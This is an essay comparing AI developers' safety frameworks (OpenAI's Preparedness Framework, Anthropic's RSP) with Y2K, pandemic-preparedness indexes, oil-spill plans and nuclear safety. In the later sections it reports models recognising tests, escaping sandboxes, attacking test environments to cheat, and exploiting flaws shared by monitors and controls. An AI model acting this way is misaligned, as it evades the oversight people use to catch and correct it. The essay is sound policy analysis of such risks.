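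The comparison between countries is weaker than it looks. The CFO argued that developing countries, and to a large extent Russia and eastern Europe, depended less on computers and were more used to coping when things broke. Some of the figures were also misleading. Sceptics said the Italian government had spent only £1.6 million, but Computer Weekly reported that this covered the running costs of Italy's coordination effort, not the repairs. Countries that spent little may also have benefited from other people's work, since a software company that corrects its product for American customers can send the same correction to Italian ones.

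Quiggin's better argument was about timing. Many programs deal with future dates, so some faults should have shown up early, and the consultancy Gartner suggested that about 30% of failures would happen before 2000. Quiggin's retrospective, *Y2K*, recalled that the absence of serious incidents during 1999 led a minority to predict a quiet New Year, even for schools, businesses and whole countries that had done almost nothing. They recommended "fix on failure", which meant repairing programs only after they broke, except in critical systems where exact timing was essential. They made this prediction in advance, which makes it more convincing than a judgement made afterwards. *The Millennium Bug: Reasons not to Panic* (1999), by the security researcher Ross Anderson, also appeared before the date. Anderson examined systems across Cambridge University, whose 150 or so departments and colleges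 resembled a broad sample of small and medium-sized businesses.

So the repairs to critical systems may well have been worth the money while much of the rest was not. The quiet New Year can't show which repairs were needed, because a successful repair and an unnecessary one have the same visible result. Suppose a bank checks 500 programs and finds 20 that would have miscalculated interest. Its engineers know the work mattered, but its customers see only that nothing happened and may reasonably wonder what they paid for. The best evidence is therefore the record of what the engineers found, and Anderson complained that many organisations had spent a fortune and then refused to share their findings. An AI developer that delays a model to fix its safeguards will have the same difficulty. If no disaster follows, people who thought the delay was pointless will feel vindicated, unless the developer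 publishes the faults it found.

Preparing for 2000 was also unusually easy to organise. Engineers knew what the fault was, so they could set a computer's clock forward to January 2000 and see what broke. They knew the date, so managers couldn't put the work off, and everyone could tell when it was too late to start. AI developers have no such date and can't run a similar test to find out how a model's successor will behave.

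A columnist for the South African technology site ITWeb thinks the comparison is still useful. In his view, talk of a computer apocalypse made a fixable engineering problem look beyond human control, and dramatic warnings about superintelligence do the same today. He wants people to ask which failures are preventable and who must do the work. Those questions help with an agent that has excessive permissions, or with a password left where a model can find it, because engineers can find and correct these faults. They help less with a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test, since nobody yet knows how to fix that.

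### COVID-19 and the country that came first

The Global Health Security Index appeared in October 2019, around the time the Covid-19 pandemic began. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, produced it with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit. The index used 140 questions to score 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, their health systems, their compliance with international norms, and wider conditions such as how well their governments worked. The United States came first with 83.5 and Britain second with 77.9. The average score was about 40.

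The ranking soon looked badly wrong. In *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses*, Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues (2020) ranked 36 mostly rich countries by cases per million people, deaths per million, tests per thousand and the share of patients who had recovered, all as of 15 May 2020, and then averaged the four ranks. The United States came 32nd, Britain 35th and the Netherlands, third on the index, came last. New Zealand, which shared 35th place in the world on the index, came first. Countries with better index rankings tended to do worse, with a correlation of −0.41.

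Some of the underlying data were poor. This method gave New Zealand a recovery rate of 124%, which is impossible, and Britain a rate below 1%, which can't have been true. These figures reflect how each country kept its records, yet recovery rates made up a quarter of the final ranking.

Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, used a better method and also found no benefit. They analysed deaths per million up to 1 July 2020 using regression, a statistical technique for separating the effects of several factors. Each additional percentage point of the population aged 65 or over was associated with a death rate about 10% higher. The index score had no significant association with the death rate. It also explained little of the variation in how quickly countries found their first case, which depended mainly on how many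 infected travellers were likely to arrive from China.

Laboratories and emergency plans are unlikely to have caused the higher death counts in these studies. One possible explanation is that well-prepared countries are better at counting their dead. They also tend to be richer, and so to have older populations. A country with few laboratories and a young population could report very few deaths even if it handled the virus badly.

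Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, published in BMJ Global Health, tried to remove both distortions. Instead of reported COVID-19 deaths they used excess deaths, meaning deaths from all causes above the number expected in normal times, as estimated for 2020 and 2021 by the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) in Seattle. To correct for age, they worked out how many people in each country would have died if COVID-19 had killed people of each age at the American rate:

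ratio = excess deaths ÷ sum over age groups of (US COVID-19 death rate at that age × number of people of that age)

If a country's age profile implied 10,000 deaths and it had 15,000 excess deaths, its ratio was 1.5. The global average, weighted by population, was 1.79.

They did this for 183 countries. Before they corrected for age, the index had a weak positive correlation with excess deaths of 0.11, which could easily have been chance. Afterwards the correlation was −0.39, so better-prepared countries tended to have fewer deaths than their age profiles would suggest. When Ledesma and colleagues also adjusted for national income, every five extra points on the index went with a ratio 0.21 lower, with a plausible range of 0.06 to 0.37.

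The association vanished when Ledesma and colleagues replaced IHME's estimates with those of the World Health Organization or The Economist. They point out that these two sources rely more on reported deaths, which could bring back the bias they were trying to remove. But the result is still fragile, because it depends on one of three sets of estimates. The team also included staff of NTI, which helps to produce the index, according to the GHS Index website's announcement of the study.

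Other work makes the reversal more believable. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, followed the larger European Union countries and Britain over time. Early in the pandemic, a higher score was associated with more deaths per person (a correlation of 0.52). By the end of 2020 there was no relationship, and by July 2021 the correlation was −0.55. Markovic, Salom and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, attributed much of the puzzle to misclassified deaths, older populations and epidemics that started earlier in developed countries. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* applies corrections one at a time. Each ten-point increase in the index was associated with about 3% more reported deaths before any correction, 7% fewer deaths after adjusting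 for missing data, and 10% fewer after also adjusting for age. Only the last figure came close to statistical significance.

The United States still did poorly, with only the 41st lowest ratio among the 57 high-income countries in Ledesma and colleagues' data. It had laboratories and plans, but states adopted different policies, early rules delayed testing, and officials gave conflicting advice. The part of the index that best predicted deaths covered general conditions such as political stability and infrastructure, and the United States ranked 30th of the 57 on it. One component of that part, government effectiveness, had a correlation of −0.60 with the ratio, stronger than that of the whole index, which suggests that having the equipment helped less than having a government that could use it.

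Grading AI companies on their safety plans could produce the same kind of error as the index's rating of the United States, and the error would be harder to detect. Researchers could check the index because one virus reached nearly every country within months. There are only a few frontier developers, each with its own models, which is too few for a regression like the one run on 183 countries. Unlike a health ministry, a developer also makes the hazard it is preparing for and decides when to release it.

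### Plans for cleaning up oil

In *Mission Improbable*, the sociologist Lee Clarke calls plans that exist to reassure people "fantasy documents". They have no real chance of working, but they let an organisation and the public feel that somebody is in control.

Clarke had studied an example first-hand. Just after midnight on 24 March 1989, the tanker Exxon Valdez ran onto a reef in Prince William Sound, Alaska, and spilled nearly 11 million gallons of oil. That July he spent ten days in Alaska interviewing officials and collecting documents. *Organizational Foresight and the Exxon Oil Spill* (Clarke 1989) reported that at least five contingency plans covered the area. The most relevant belonged to Alyeska, the consortium of seven oil companies that ran the Alaska pipeline and had promised to respond first. It was 248 pages long, and perhaps two thirds of it was maps and lists of equipment.

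Alyeska's plan did include a spill of 200,000 barrels, because state regulators had insisted on it over the company's objections. The scenario took up about two pages and began by calling such a spill highly unlikely. Clarke compared it with what happened. (A boom is a floating barrier that stops oil from spreading, and dispersants are chemicals that break it up.)

| | Alyeska's plan for 200,000 barrels | The Exxon Valdez spill |
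|---|---|---|
| Weather | Light winds of 5 knots and low seas throughout | Calm for two days, then winds of 70 miles per hour |
| Booms | On site within 5 hours | Around the ship about 35 hours after it ran aground |
| Dispersants | Aircraft spray the slick | 4,000 gallons in stock, when the job needed nearly 500,000 |
| Coordination | Every agency knows its role and communications never fail | Hours and days of dispute about who was in charge |
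| Oil | Half recovered at sea, 5% left in the environment | Nearly 1,100 miles of shoreline oiled within two weeks |

The barge that should have carried the booms was awaiting replacement, and workers had unloaded its equipment. Reloading the barge took ten hours. But Clarke doubted that the plan would have saved the Sound even if people had carried it out quickly and well, since the slick was probably too big for any amount of boom and the chemicals weren't there.

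Clarke rejected greed as a full explanation. The Coast Guard had cut back its monitoring of ships, and the state's environmental regulator had approved Alyeska's plan without writing one of its own. After twelve years without a catastrophe, all of them had come to treat the good record as proof of safety and to screen out evidence against it. Clarke called this the disqualification heuristic. Such evidence was available, since at least one spill of more than 7.5 million gallons could be expected somewhere in the world every year.

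Twenty-one years later, the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, and oil escaped from the well beneath it for 87 days. BP had claimed in its regional plan that the company and its contractors could recover nearly 500,000 barrels a day. According to a federal estimate that August, skimming boats had collected about 3% of the roughly 4.9 million barrels that escaped. The plan also listed walruses, which do not live in the Gulf, among the local animals. Grist (2010) interviewed Clarke during the disaster about why BP seemed to have so little in reserve once its main safety device, the blowout preventer, had failed.

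BP's competitors were not obviously better prepared. At a congressional hearing that June, a critic said that ExxonMobil's plan for the Gulf had 40 pages on dealing with the media and only nine on cleaning up a spill. Holan (2010), in *Exxon oil spill clean-up plan has long, detailed media-relations section*, checked the claim and rated it mostly true.

Page counts are a crude test. Clarke's method is also limited, because he could show that a plan and a response had little in common, but not how much worse the response would have been without a plan. Still, before the ship sailed, anyone could have compared the 4,000 gallons of dispersant with the 500,000 needed.

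An AI developer's plan is harder to check in this way. Oil spreads according to laws that engineers understand, and the volume of the tanker limits the size of the spill. Nobody can say how many staff or how much computing power a developer would need to stop a model from escaping. But developers can practise much more easily than oil companies can. Alyeska couldn't pour 200,000 barrels into the Sound to test its booms, but a developer can let a model escape into a mock network and time how long staff take to catch it.

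### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a valve in the cooling system of a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, stuck open. A light in the control room went out when the valve received its signal to close, and the operators assumed it had closed. Cooling water was escaping, but other instruments led the operators to think the system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply. Part of the reactor core melted. NEI's *40 Years After Three Mile Island*, from the American nuclear industry's trade association, attributes the accident to a combination of equipment failure and operators who at times couldn't understand the reactor's condition, and says there were no reported injuries.

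In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are unavoidable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, and that better operators would not solve the problem. In a complex system, parts interact in ways that designers didn't foresee and operators can't see. In a tightly coupled one, each failure leads to the next too quickly for anyone to stop and think. A nuclear reactor has both properties, whereas a university is complex but loosely coupled, because a timetable mistake can wait a few days to be fixed. Adding safety devices may not help, because each one is another part that can interact with the rest.

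Perrow also thought that managers of such systems face two conflicting needs that an organisation can't fully meet. The systems are complex, so people on the spot must be free to improvise when something unexpected happens, but they are also tightly coupled, which leaves no time for improvisation and requires strict central control.

A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, studied organisations that seemed to manage it. They watched air traffic controllers, a nuclear plant and the crews of aircraft carriers, who land jets on a moving deck at night. These organisations trained constantly, had more than one person check anything critical, and treated small errors as warnings. Who had authority depended on the situation. On the carriers, officers normally gave the orders, but even a junior sailor could halt a landing when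 something went wrong on deck.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. By "normal" Perrow meant that accidents follow from the nature of the system, not that they are frequent, so a carrier that has gone years without a disaster doesn't prove him wrong. The Berkeley group chose organisations that already had good records, so its work can't show how many others had the same habits and failed anyway. The practical question is whether good habits can make accidents rare enough. One partial meltdown in several decades might be acceptable for a reactor, but even one failure would be too many for superintelligence if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about it.

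Within nine months of the Three Mile Island accident, American utilities had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to promote what its *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* calls the highest levels of safety and reliability. INPO sets standards, inspects plants and shares lessons from one plant with the others.

The utilities had a selfish reason to support INPO. The federal Price-Anderson Act requires each reactor owner to contribute to the damages if another owner's reactor has a bad enough accident. Devanney, a critic of the government's nuclear regulator, writes that Three Mile Island made the owners realise they were in effect each other's insurers. They pay for INPO, and membership is voluntary in theory, but a plant that didn't join would find it almost impossible to get insurance. Devanney also thinks INPO's inspectors were better than the government's because they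 were experienced plant operators who knew where to look.

American plants have become safer and more reliable since then, but nobody has isolated INPO's contribution. NEI's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020) credits INPO along with the utilities' own safety culture, a strong independent regulator and a new focus on the largest risks. All of these changed over the same decades, and no comparable group of American plants went without INPO.

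#### The call for nuclear engineers in AI

In October 2026 David Robinson, who had just left OpenAI, argued that frontier AI developers should run like nuclear plants or busy airports, with layers of backup and slow, careful planning, so that one person's mistake can't lead to disaster. He had worked at OpenAI for three and a half years, overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches and led the drafting of its safety framework, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-OpenAI engineer says AI needs layers of safety, like nuclear plants*. In an essay for The Atlantic, he wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error" (quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*, 2026), but he thought the stakes had become too high for that approach.

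He wanted the companies to bring in safety experts from nuclear engineering and aviation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models*. Drudge Retort's *AI Safety Employee Quits, Calls for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* quotes him as writing that AI companies don't know how to get things nearly perfect the first time, "but other people do". OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, as People Matters' *Former OpenAI safety employee warns company culture is failing to keep pace* reported.

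Robinson knew OpenAI's safety work firsthand, and his point about culture fits what the Berkeley group saw on carriers. But the nuclear industry founded INPO only after a reactor had partly melted, and it could do so because the industry survived the accident. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* reports that Robinson himself expects a major loss of control over AI to do much more harm than a single meltdown.

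Layers of backup may also protect less well against AI. Suppose a developer has three safeguards that each fail once in a hundred attempts. If they fail independently, all three will fail together once in a million attempts. But if one attempt in a thousand uses a trick that defeats all three, they will fail together about once in a thousand attempts. Nuclear engineers worry about this too, because a flood can disable both a pump and its spare. A model that is very good at breaking into computers is a worse problem, because the sandbox, the monitoring and the access controls are all software, and the model may search for a flaw they share.

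The incentives also differ. In 1979 most American utilities were regional monopolies, so one in Ohio could tell one in Georgia about its mistakes without losing customers. AI companies compete for the same customers and staff, and they don't have to pay for each other's accidents. Governments could make them share that liability with a law like Price-Anderson. Without one, an AI version of INPO would lack the pressure that made plant owners take the original seriously.

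### What separated useful preparation from paper preparation

Clarke contrasted Alyeska with nuclear operators and airline pilots, who train for emergencies in simulators. A rehearsal would probably have revealed that the barge was out of service and the dispersant was in Arizona. The pandemic data are less clear. Ledesma and colleagues tested many items, including whether countries exercised their response plans. Five more points on that item was associated with a ratio 0.11 lower, but the uncertainty range included no effect. The index relies on public information, which probably doesn't show whether an exercise was a surprise drill or a meeting with slides. Rehearsal is most useful when the people running it are willing to see it fail. An AI developer might run an unannounced drill at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, telling the staff on duty that a model has escaped.

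Those staff also need the authority to act. Clarke quotes an official who compared the response in Alaska to an airline pilot who loses an engine and radios the chief executive for instructions. In its plan for a smaller spill, Alyeska had promised to protect the salmon hatchery at Sawmill Bay within six hours. When no major organisation did so for several days, local fishermen pooled their money, bought booms from as far away as Japan and saved the bay. An engineer who sees an AI agent probing an outside network shouldn't have to find a vice-president before halting a training run, even one that costs millions of dollars. The sailor on the carrier deck can stop a landing because everyone has agreed beforehand not to punish a false alarm.

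Outside inspection did little good when the inspectors only read documents. Alaska's regulators asked for a plan for a large oil spill and approved a two-page one that assumed perfect weather. INPO sends people who have run reactors to observe how a plant works, and its members find their conclusions very hard to ignore. An inspector of an AI company would need similar expertise and access, and some way to ensure that a bad report has serious consequences for the company.

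Knowing the hazard helped most in the year 2000 case, where engineers could test for the exact fault. It wasn't enough in Alaska, where people knew what a tanker could spill and were still unprepared. But people can't design useful drills or inspections without knowing what hazard they are for. AI developers can identify some hazards. Once a model has escaped through a particular hole in a sandbox, for example, engineers can close the hole, attack the sandbox again and let outsiders check the result. They can't yet do the same for a model that hides its behaviour during tests, because they would first have to know what it was hiding.

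## The plans and thresholds AI developers have written

AI developers' plans are longer than the two pages Alyeska wrote on a large oil spill, and parts of them are much more specific. The main ones are safety frameworks, which companies began to publish in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one, and four more made the same promise later. Twelve companies had published one by December 2025, according to METR's comparison, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

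Nine of the twelve plans contained capability thresholds, while those of Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA did not. All twelve described safeguards for released models, but only eight gave conditions for halting development. Only seven committed the company to tests that try to draw out everything a model can do. Less thorough testing is less likely to show that a model has crossed a threshold.

METR found thresholds in the policies of nine of the twelve companies. Its count doesn't support a claim in the press that nine have moved their thresholds, though OpenAI and Anthropic certainly have.

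### From a named danger to a safeguard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the most useful one to follow, because OpenAI has since taken a model through every step of it:

1. OpenAI names a danger. It tracks an ability if it can explain how that ability would lead to severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. It must also be able to measure the ability. The harm has to be something people couldn't already do with older tools, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. In 2025 OpenAI tracked three abilities: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research.
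2. It sets thresholds. A model with a High ability makes an existing kind of attack much easier. A model with a Critical ability creates a threat of a new kind.
3. It tests the model. Automated tests come first, and OpenAI decides in advance which score would suggest that the model has crossed a threshold. Testers use a version that almost never refuses, because attackers may find a way round refusals. Experts can then investigate further.
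4. It compares the results with the threshold. A group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group reads the results and weighs them with any other evidence.
5. It adds safeguards or stops. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model needs them while OpenAI is still developing it. The advisory group makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leaders decide, and a committee of the board oversees them.

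OpenAI treats even a thorough test as a lower bound, since people may later find ways to get more out of the same model.

### OpenAI's cyber levels in 2026

For hacking, the two levels look like this. (A zero-day is a software flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about.)

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the search for useful flaws and ways to exploit them | Find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal |
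| What OpenAI must do | Secure the model, guard against misuse before release, and guard against misalignment before large-scale use by its own staff | Halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security that meet a Critical standard |

In February 2026 OpenAI released the first model that it treated as High. OpenAI sometimes gives a model the higher rating as a precaution. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document that it wrote to comply with California and European Union laws, describes treating models as over a threshold when OpenAI couldn't rule that out, even without direct evidence.

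OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it couldn't rule out the Critical level for Astra, which was then unreleased. It confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026) and released the model two days later. The move from High to Critical, the top of the scale, had taken about seven months.

OpenAI's safeguards for Astra cover two routes to harm. The first is a person using the model for an attack. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more reliably, added automated detectors, and at first gave its most advanced hacking abilities only to a small group of testers. On a set of requests that try to get round the model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But attackers can try again. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten attempts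 would succeed is about 59%. Real attempts wouldn't be independent, but the risk from repeated attempts means OpenAI depends heavily on its detectors, which might catch an attacker before an attempt succeeds.

The second route is the model acting without authorisation. OpenAI gave Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol extremely hard hacking tasks in a simulated environment, along with a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because Astra often recognises tests. OpenAI also added a monitor that checks the model's reasoning and actions and stops anything that looks unauthorised.

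The threshold led OpenAI to delay parts of Astra's development, strengthen its safeguards and limit access. But the rating alone did not keep the model from customers. In November OpenAI also rated GPT-6 Cyber, a model specialised in finding and exploiting flaws, as Critical, and released it to a small group of vetted customers, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

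### Where the chain can break

#### Tests that stop telling models apart

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. A perfect score doesn't show how far a model's abilities exceed the test, and OpenAI also worried that the answers may have been in Astra's training data. It therefore built a replacement from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code on web pages. Astra did much better than Sol on these too, and in the process it exploited two flaws that were new to OpenAI's testers. Experts then used Astra to attack a well-defended browser and operating system, and it broke into both.

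OpenAI could reach a confident judgement because it went beyond the standard test. But the replacement test will also become less useful, since those 20 flaws may appear in later models' training data. The rating scale is limited too, because Critical is its top level. A model ten times better at hacking than Astra would get the same rating, and no further threshold would require OpenAI to strengthen its safeguards.

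OpenAI could also notice too late that it has crossed the Critical threshold for speeding up AI research. A model reaches that threshold if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time that took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI gives four weeks per generation as an example. At that pace, it would go through about three generations of models if it took three months to confirm the speedup. OpenAI calls the speedup a lagging indicator and relies on the superhuman scientist test for earlier warning, but its staff could argue for a long time about whether a model meets that test.

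#### Safeguards that don't exist yet

In April 2025 OpenAI had not worked out what safeguards a model at the Critical level would need, so its rule was to halt development until it had. It also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

On 7 August 2026, before it had described its safeguards, OpenAI said that it couldn't rule out that its model had reached the Critical level. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which OpenAI published on 18 August, describes a partial halt in which the company held back its largest planned training run but continued smaller runs and evaluations under tighter controls. If the framework's rule on stopping applied as soon as OpenAI couldn't rule out the Critical level, this fell short of a halt. OpenAI could answer that it confirmed the rating only on 1 September, when it also described its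 safeguards. The framework allows both readings, which is a flaw in a rule about when to stop.

OpenAI also promised in the August post to change the framework. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting all of it, but OpenAI described an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the existing one. The company does not appear to have published a new version by the end of November.

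OpenAI had already put some new requirements into practice. When its monitoring system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to confirm that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. These rules are much more concrete than the 2025 instruction to halt, and outsiders could more easily hold OpenAI to them if they were in the framework.

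#### Rules that the developer can rewrite

OpenAI's first framework had thresholds for persuasion, including one for a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief. OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025, arguing that the risks of persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm and that many of them needed society-wide solutions. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi replied that OpenAI still has a responsibility to address these risks even if a wider response is needed. He also put the argument to o3, an OpenAI model, which recommended bringing persuasion back at least as a subject for research.

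A developer can also have plenty of room under a rule without rewriting it. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about the 2025 version, praises its clearer structure and its attention to misaligned models inside the company. But the post concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because OpenAI doesn't specify how confident it must be that its safeguards work. The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk. In Astra's case, OpenAI wrote this standard, built the safeguards and decided that they met it.

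Anthropic has also changed its thresholds for automating AI research and for developing new biological and chemical weapons, according to its *Risk Report* (2026) from August. A company should revise its thresholds as it learns more about a danger, so a change like this isn't necessarily a retreat. But the timing is awkward when the company is close to the threshold it is revising.

California law now makes it harder for large AI developers to change their own rules quietly. Senate Bill 53, which METR's comparison quotes, requires them to publish a framework and comply with it. OpenAI promises to publish any material change to its governance framework, with the reasons, within 30 days. The governance framework also sets a lower threshold for severe harm than the Preparedness Framework: more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. But it mainly covers models that OpenAI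 has released, and the escapes of 2026 happened during testing.

### When rivals are less careful

A framework may also contain exceptions. OpenAI and Anthropic have both described conditions under which they may do less than they otherwise would, and these conditions depend on what their competitors do.

OpenAI's clause, from April 2025, applies if the company can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements for that kind of danger, but it must first judge that doing so wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to show that they are.

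OpenAI's reason is that another developer's release could raise the risk to everyone and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce it. This makes sense for misuse, because refusing to help criminals protects fewer people if they can already get the same help from another company's chatbot. It makes much less sense for a model that acts on its own, because a competitor's careless release doesn't make OpenAI's model any less likely to escape.

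The condition about keeping stronger safeguards would stop two companies with the same clause from undercutting each other. But if the least careful developer has almost no safeguards, the others could weaken theirs a great deal and still meet the condition, and each might decide that its own small addition to the risk doesn't matter.

OpenAI would also have trouble confirming what its competitors do. It can test a competitor's public model, but it can't see how the competitor monitors it. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026) acknowledges that the company makes decisions without knowing its rivals' standards, and proposes thresholds that all developers would share.

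Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Under version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor (Semafor, 2026, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*). Anthropic can therefore carry on simply because a competitor is close behind or ahead, whereas OpenAI's clause lets it lower its safeguards after a competitor has released something dangerous.

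Anthropic justifies this by arguing that a developer that falls behind loses its influence over safety. Later in the year it said that "you can't do safety from second place". Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, included that remark in a list of complaints against the company, which thezvi reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Calvin also complained that version 3 abandons Anthropic's commitments to slow down or stop unilaterally.

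Amodei replied by listing sacrifices Anthropic had made, such as delaying its Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. thezvi agreed that these were sacrifices. But Calvin was complaining about the loss of a promise, and people want promises from a company so that it will keep to them even when it would rather do something else.

Anthropic can still choose to wait. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that late in 2026 the company postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, although no incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. If he is right, Anthropic will seldom have a significant lead, so its remaining pledge will seldom apply.

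The new policy relies more on public reporting. Anthropic publishes risk reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals with target dates. One goal was to build an automated system that could find ways round the company's safeguards against chemical and biological weapons at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. The target was 1 January 2027, and Anthropic announced that it had finished on 6 October 2026 (*Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, 2026). This is real preparation, and the published test makes it easier to judge. But a company that misses a roadmap target can set a new date, whereas under the old policy it would have had to stop.

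The policy still contains some triggers. In November Anthropic announced that it had activated part of the policy, according to a Financial Times report summarised in the Swedish article *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (Techkoll, 2026).

### Work that can't wait for a threshold

Some preparations take so long that a developer has to start them well before a test shows they are necessary. In September 2024 Sam Bowman, a safety researcher at Anthropic, published a checklist of what a developer would have to do before, during and after the arrival of transformative AI.

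Before transformative AI arrived, the developer would need tests strict enough to catch real dangers but not so strict that they caused needless pauses. It would have to collect clear demonstrations of how AI can go wrong. Its security would have to stop all but the most sophisticated government attacks. In the second period, it would use AI to help solve alignment, or a closely related problem such as making AI reliably accept correction. Bowman thought the solution would have to be finished by the end of that period, after which governments and other institutions would be making many of the big decisions.

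Two years later Anthropic had made progress on some of this. It searches for weaknesses automatically, and Mathur reported that it had set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues. That number is evidence that Anthropic had done a lot of work and that a lot remained. The incidents of 2026 provided real examples of AI going wrong, so nobody needs to stage demonstrations any more, but no developer has solved alignment.

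Other safety researchers criticised the checklist when it appeared. One thought that any AI able to speed up research more than fivefold would need protection against even the most determined governments, a standard Bowman had postponed. He also asked which research would actually solve alignment. Another asked why Anthropic had to build frontier models at all, when much of the early work on the list seemed possible with slightly less advanced ones.

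OpenAI's Superalignment team, which the company disbanded in 2024, planned to build an automated alignment researcher and had a deadline and a computing budget. OpenAI had promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023, to be used over four years. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received it and that the company had repeatedly turned down the team's requests.

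A budget of this kind is easy to check, but only if the company publishes what it spends. The 20% that OpenAI estimated for monitoring in 2026 covers models that are already running, while Superalignment's share was for research into making future models safe.

#### Arguing that a system is safe

A developer that relies on thresholds strengthens its safeguards once a model looks dangerous. A safety case instead puts the burden of proof on the developer, which must give a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. British regulators have long required safety cases from nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms. In September 2026, OpenAI published a post on using safety cases for AI training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) lists them among the company's new processes and describes safety reviews before a model moves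 from research to use by its staff, and then to customers.

OpenAI's 2025 framework had already set out several claims that could support such an argument about a misaligned model:

- the model isn't able to cause severe harm on its own;
- it has good enough values, or follows instructions well enough, that it wouldn't;
- people and other AI systems would catch it if it tried;
- it has no access to anything it could use to do the harm.

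The first claim is almost enough for a weak model. As its models improve, a developer can no longer rely on that claim and has to make the others strong enough to replace it. In November, OpenAI wrote that it couldn't yet fully rely on alignment during training, so it relied heavily on restricting access and on monitoring. It now thinks frontier training should take place without live internet access, and it has teams of its strongest models try to break out. But if the monitors depend on reading the chain of thought, the argument gets weaker as the chain of thought becomes less reliable.

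Anthropic's August risk report contains a full argument of this kind. One of Anthropic's claims in it is that the models are very unlikely to have a severe, pervasive misalignment that the company hasn't discovered. Anthropic supports this with four kinds of evidence: its experience with earlier models, its experience with deliberately adversarial training, the way it trained the models in question, and its tests of their alignment. It concludes from two of these that such misalignment is unlikely, and from the other two only that it is somewhat unlikely.

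Combining these four into "very unlikely" is reasonable if they don't share a weakness, but they may well share one. Anthropic lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. That would undermine the tests of the current models and could also undermine what Anthropic learned from earlier ones. The report includes a review of the argument by Claude, but this offers limited reassurance because the argument is about Claude models. According to thezvi, METR questioned the methodology of Anthropic's risk reporting but agreed that the risk was low.

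Even so, this is better than a bare statement that a model is safe, because a critic can point to a particular claim and explain why it is wrong.

#### Rehearsing a catastrophe

On 9 October 2026 Axios reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately working through what might happen after a catastrophic AI event. *The Clause That Can't Fire* (Herbst, 2026) quotes the report at length. The executives expected a large cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water, and were preparing for a public and political revolt afterwards. By Herbst's account, they were testing worst cases and trying to educate members of Congress. They thought no regulation could pass at the time, and wanted to influence the laws politicians would turn to after a disaster.

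OpenAI replied that its exercises cover a range of scenarios and that it treats none of them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

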